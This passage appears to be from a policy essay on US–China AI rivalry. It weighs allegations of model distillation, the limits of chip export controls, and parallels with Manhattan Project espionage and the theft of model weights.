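| September | Anthropic, according to ClawBeat | Seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |
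| 30 September | OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |
| October | Anonymous sources, according to IBTimes UK | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Heavy use of GPT-6 Astra's answers, no figure given |

None of these allegations rests on a court's finding. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish the alleged campaigns. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over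 sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Anthropic and OpenAI are interested parties, since both compete with the companies they accuse. Their logs of who asked what can be good evidence that a group of accounts was harvesting answers, and perhaps of who controlled the accounts, but they can't show whether a developer trained on the answers or how much its model improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy therefore goes well beyond the published numbers.

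The best evidence that distillation is common comes from Chinese documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review published in The Straits Times, covers more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies building software to automate the collection of outputs. The people who wrote these documents had no reason to support an American accusation. But the review is mostly about smaller, cheaper models, and it says distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

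In February Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than one per cent of the total. But 150,000 good answers would still make up nearly a fifth of a set the size of the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which had about 800,000 examples.

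The US agencies also say that DeepSeek used its campaigns to train R1 and V3. This appears to contradict what DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees, but the two statements overlap only partly. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, while the agencies also mention Claude, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek said it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for V3-Base, while the agencies refer to V3, which had further training. The accusation makes deliberate copying more likely than it looked from the scientific papers alone, but it does not account for the experiments in which reinforcement learning improved a model's mathematics without examples to imitate.

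A sudden loss of access would be a better test of how much the accused companies depend on distillation. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, new safeguards cut harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, a cut that large should slow the companies' progress. But the same article cites sources who say the developers moved on to OpenAI's models, which would spoil the test. The remaining data could also be enough. A 90 per cent cut to 16 million exchanges leaves 1.6 million, twice the number of examples used to fine-tune R1, while a 99 per cent cut leaves 160,000.

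Blocking accounts does not cut off every source of a model's outputs either. Martindale suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties.

A Follower cannot distill a model it has no access to, so it normally has to wait for the release. It then needs time to collect the model's answers and train on them. Distillation can shorten the Follower's lag to a few weeks on skills that are easy to copy, but a model that only imitates another will not overtake it. To get ahead, the Follower needs a method of its own, such as reinforcement learning.

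### Are chips the new uranium?

A Follower cannot replace advanced AI chips with documents, just as it could not replace uranium. The United States has tried to keep these chips from its main rival, as Groves tried to do with uranium ore. It began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and, according to The Straits Times, announced further limits on 16 November 2026.

Chinese interest in distillation as a way to save computing power suggests that the export controls have some effect. But it is weak evidence of how much they constrain developers, because developers with plenty of chips also like to save money. R1 is evidence that the controls left Chinese developers considerable room. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rules, and the final training needed only 512 of them. The US government banned exports of the H800 too in October 2023,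 but DeepSeek was still using it more than a year later.

Open models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading models by an estimated four to seven months. This suggests that chip controls have not yet caused a long delay on the tests researchers use. These estimates don't show how large the lag would be without distillation, or whether Chinese companies have enough chips to serve many customers.

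The comparison with uranium fails first because a reactor needs a minimum load. With half as much uranium, Kurchatov's experimental reactor would not have sustained a chain reaction at all. A shortage of chips usually makes work slower or models smaller instead of stopping the project. Training time is roughly

*T* = *W* / (*n* × *v*)

where *W* is the amount of computation, *n* the number of chips and *v* the speed of each. Suppose a leader finishes a training run in three months. A Follower with a quarter as many chips, each half as fast, would take eight times as long, or two years. It could also run an eighth of the computation and have a weaker model in three months. If researchers meanwhile find a way to get the same result with an eighth of the work, the Follower can train the full model in three months after all.

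Chips also improve every year, whereas uranium ore bought in 1945 was just as useful in 1949. If new chips became 1.5 times as fast each year and a Follower could buy none of them, the newest chips would be about 3.4 times as fast as the Follower's after three years, even if the two started equal. Chip controls could therefore become more effective over time, provided they hold. Groves's policy became less effective because Soviet prospectors kept finding ore. The closest Chinese equivalent to prospecting is building better chip factories, which is much harder than finding a mine but would have a similar effect if it succeeded.

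Chips are easier to smuggle than ore. The Soviet reactors needed many tons of uranium, but a few hundred chips, enough for a training run like R1's, fit in a truck. A developer can also rent chips in another country, train a model there over the internet and download the weights. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to make plutonium in American reactors. Compute is therefore harder to withhold than uranium unless the controls also cover remote use.

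The Soviet Union could store a finished bomb without adding uranium, but a model needs chips for as long as people use it. Suppose each chip can serve 100 users at once. A thief with 1,000 chips could then serve 100,000 people, while the owner, with a million chips, could serve 100 million with the same model. Denying a country chips therefore limits what it gains from a model even after it has stolen the weights.

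### Two lessons from the atomic spies

Ord thinks even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. The main leaks to the Soviet Union fit this range fairly well.

| British or American result | Date | Reached Moscow | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First isolation of plutonium | Early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
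| MAUD report | July 1941 | September or October 1941 | 2 to 3 months |
| First reactor | December 1942 | Apparently after 3 July 1943 | At least 7 months |
| Successful test of the plutonium bomb | July 1945 | June to October 1945 | 3 months at most |

Ord infers from this that rival AI teams would be only just behind, so the leader would have almost no time to work on safety after reaching a dangerous capability. This inference is less well supported than the interval itself. The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report for about a year, and it tested RDS-1 almost four years after receiving the detailed design. Getting an idea puts a Follower just behind only if the Follower already has everything else it needs. DeepSeek had nearly everything else when it trained R1, but a developer without enough chips for a larger model would not.

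Ord's interval is also hard to test on AI, because outsiders rarely know when a company made a breakthrough. R1 followed o1 within his range, but DeepSeek may have found the method on its own, in which case nothing had leaked. Two months is too long for a released model, since rivals can start collecting its answers the day it comes out. Ord's advice to do safety research alongside work on capabilities doesn't depend on whether rivals catch up by spying, distillation or independent research, because a four-month lead leaves little time for safety work.

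A 2021 study of nuclear espionage argues that spying will matter more if AI progress depends on abstract ideas, which are easy to pass on, than if it comes mainly from making models larger with known techniques. In the second case, a Follower lacks money and hardware, which stolen ideas don't supply. The study allows for exceptions, such as know-how about preparing data or assembling large amounts of computing power. It also predicts that money will be a stronger motive for AI spies than it was for the atomic spies, partly because the penalties are lower.

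Ding's case is consistent with most of this. He took know-how for assembling computing power, apparently to start a business, and no one has shown that it helped a rival. He was sentenced to just under a year in prison, whereas a British court gave Fuchs 14 years. But the case of one disorganised thief is weak evidence of what a well-funded government could do with the same files.

The study also argues that secrecy and control of materials can support each other. The American hold on uranium would have hurt the Soviet Union more if spies had not helped it find the plutonium route. Weak protection of model outputs may undermine chip controls in a similar way, because a developer that can copy a skill from an American model through distillation needs less computing power to produce it.

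The study's contrast between ideas and scale applies less well to model weights. The expensive product of scale in the Manhattan Project was fissile material, above all enriched uranium, which spies could not carry home in useful amounts, whereas in AI it is a set of files. If models improve mainly because companies spend more on training them, stolen weights become more valuable relative to stolen ideas, because they spare the thief a larger training bill. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also captures part of what the original developer paid for. A company that spends a hundred times as much on its next model will have more to lose if its weights are copied, though the thief will probably need more chips to run it.
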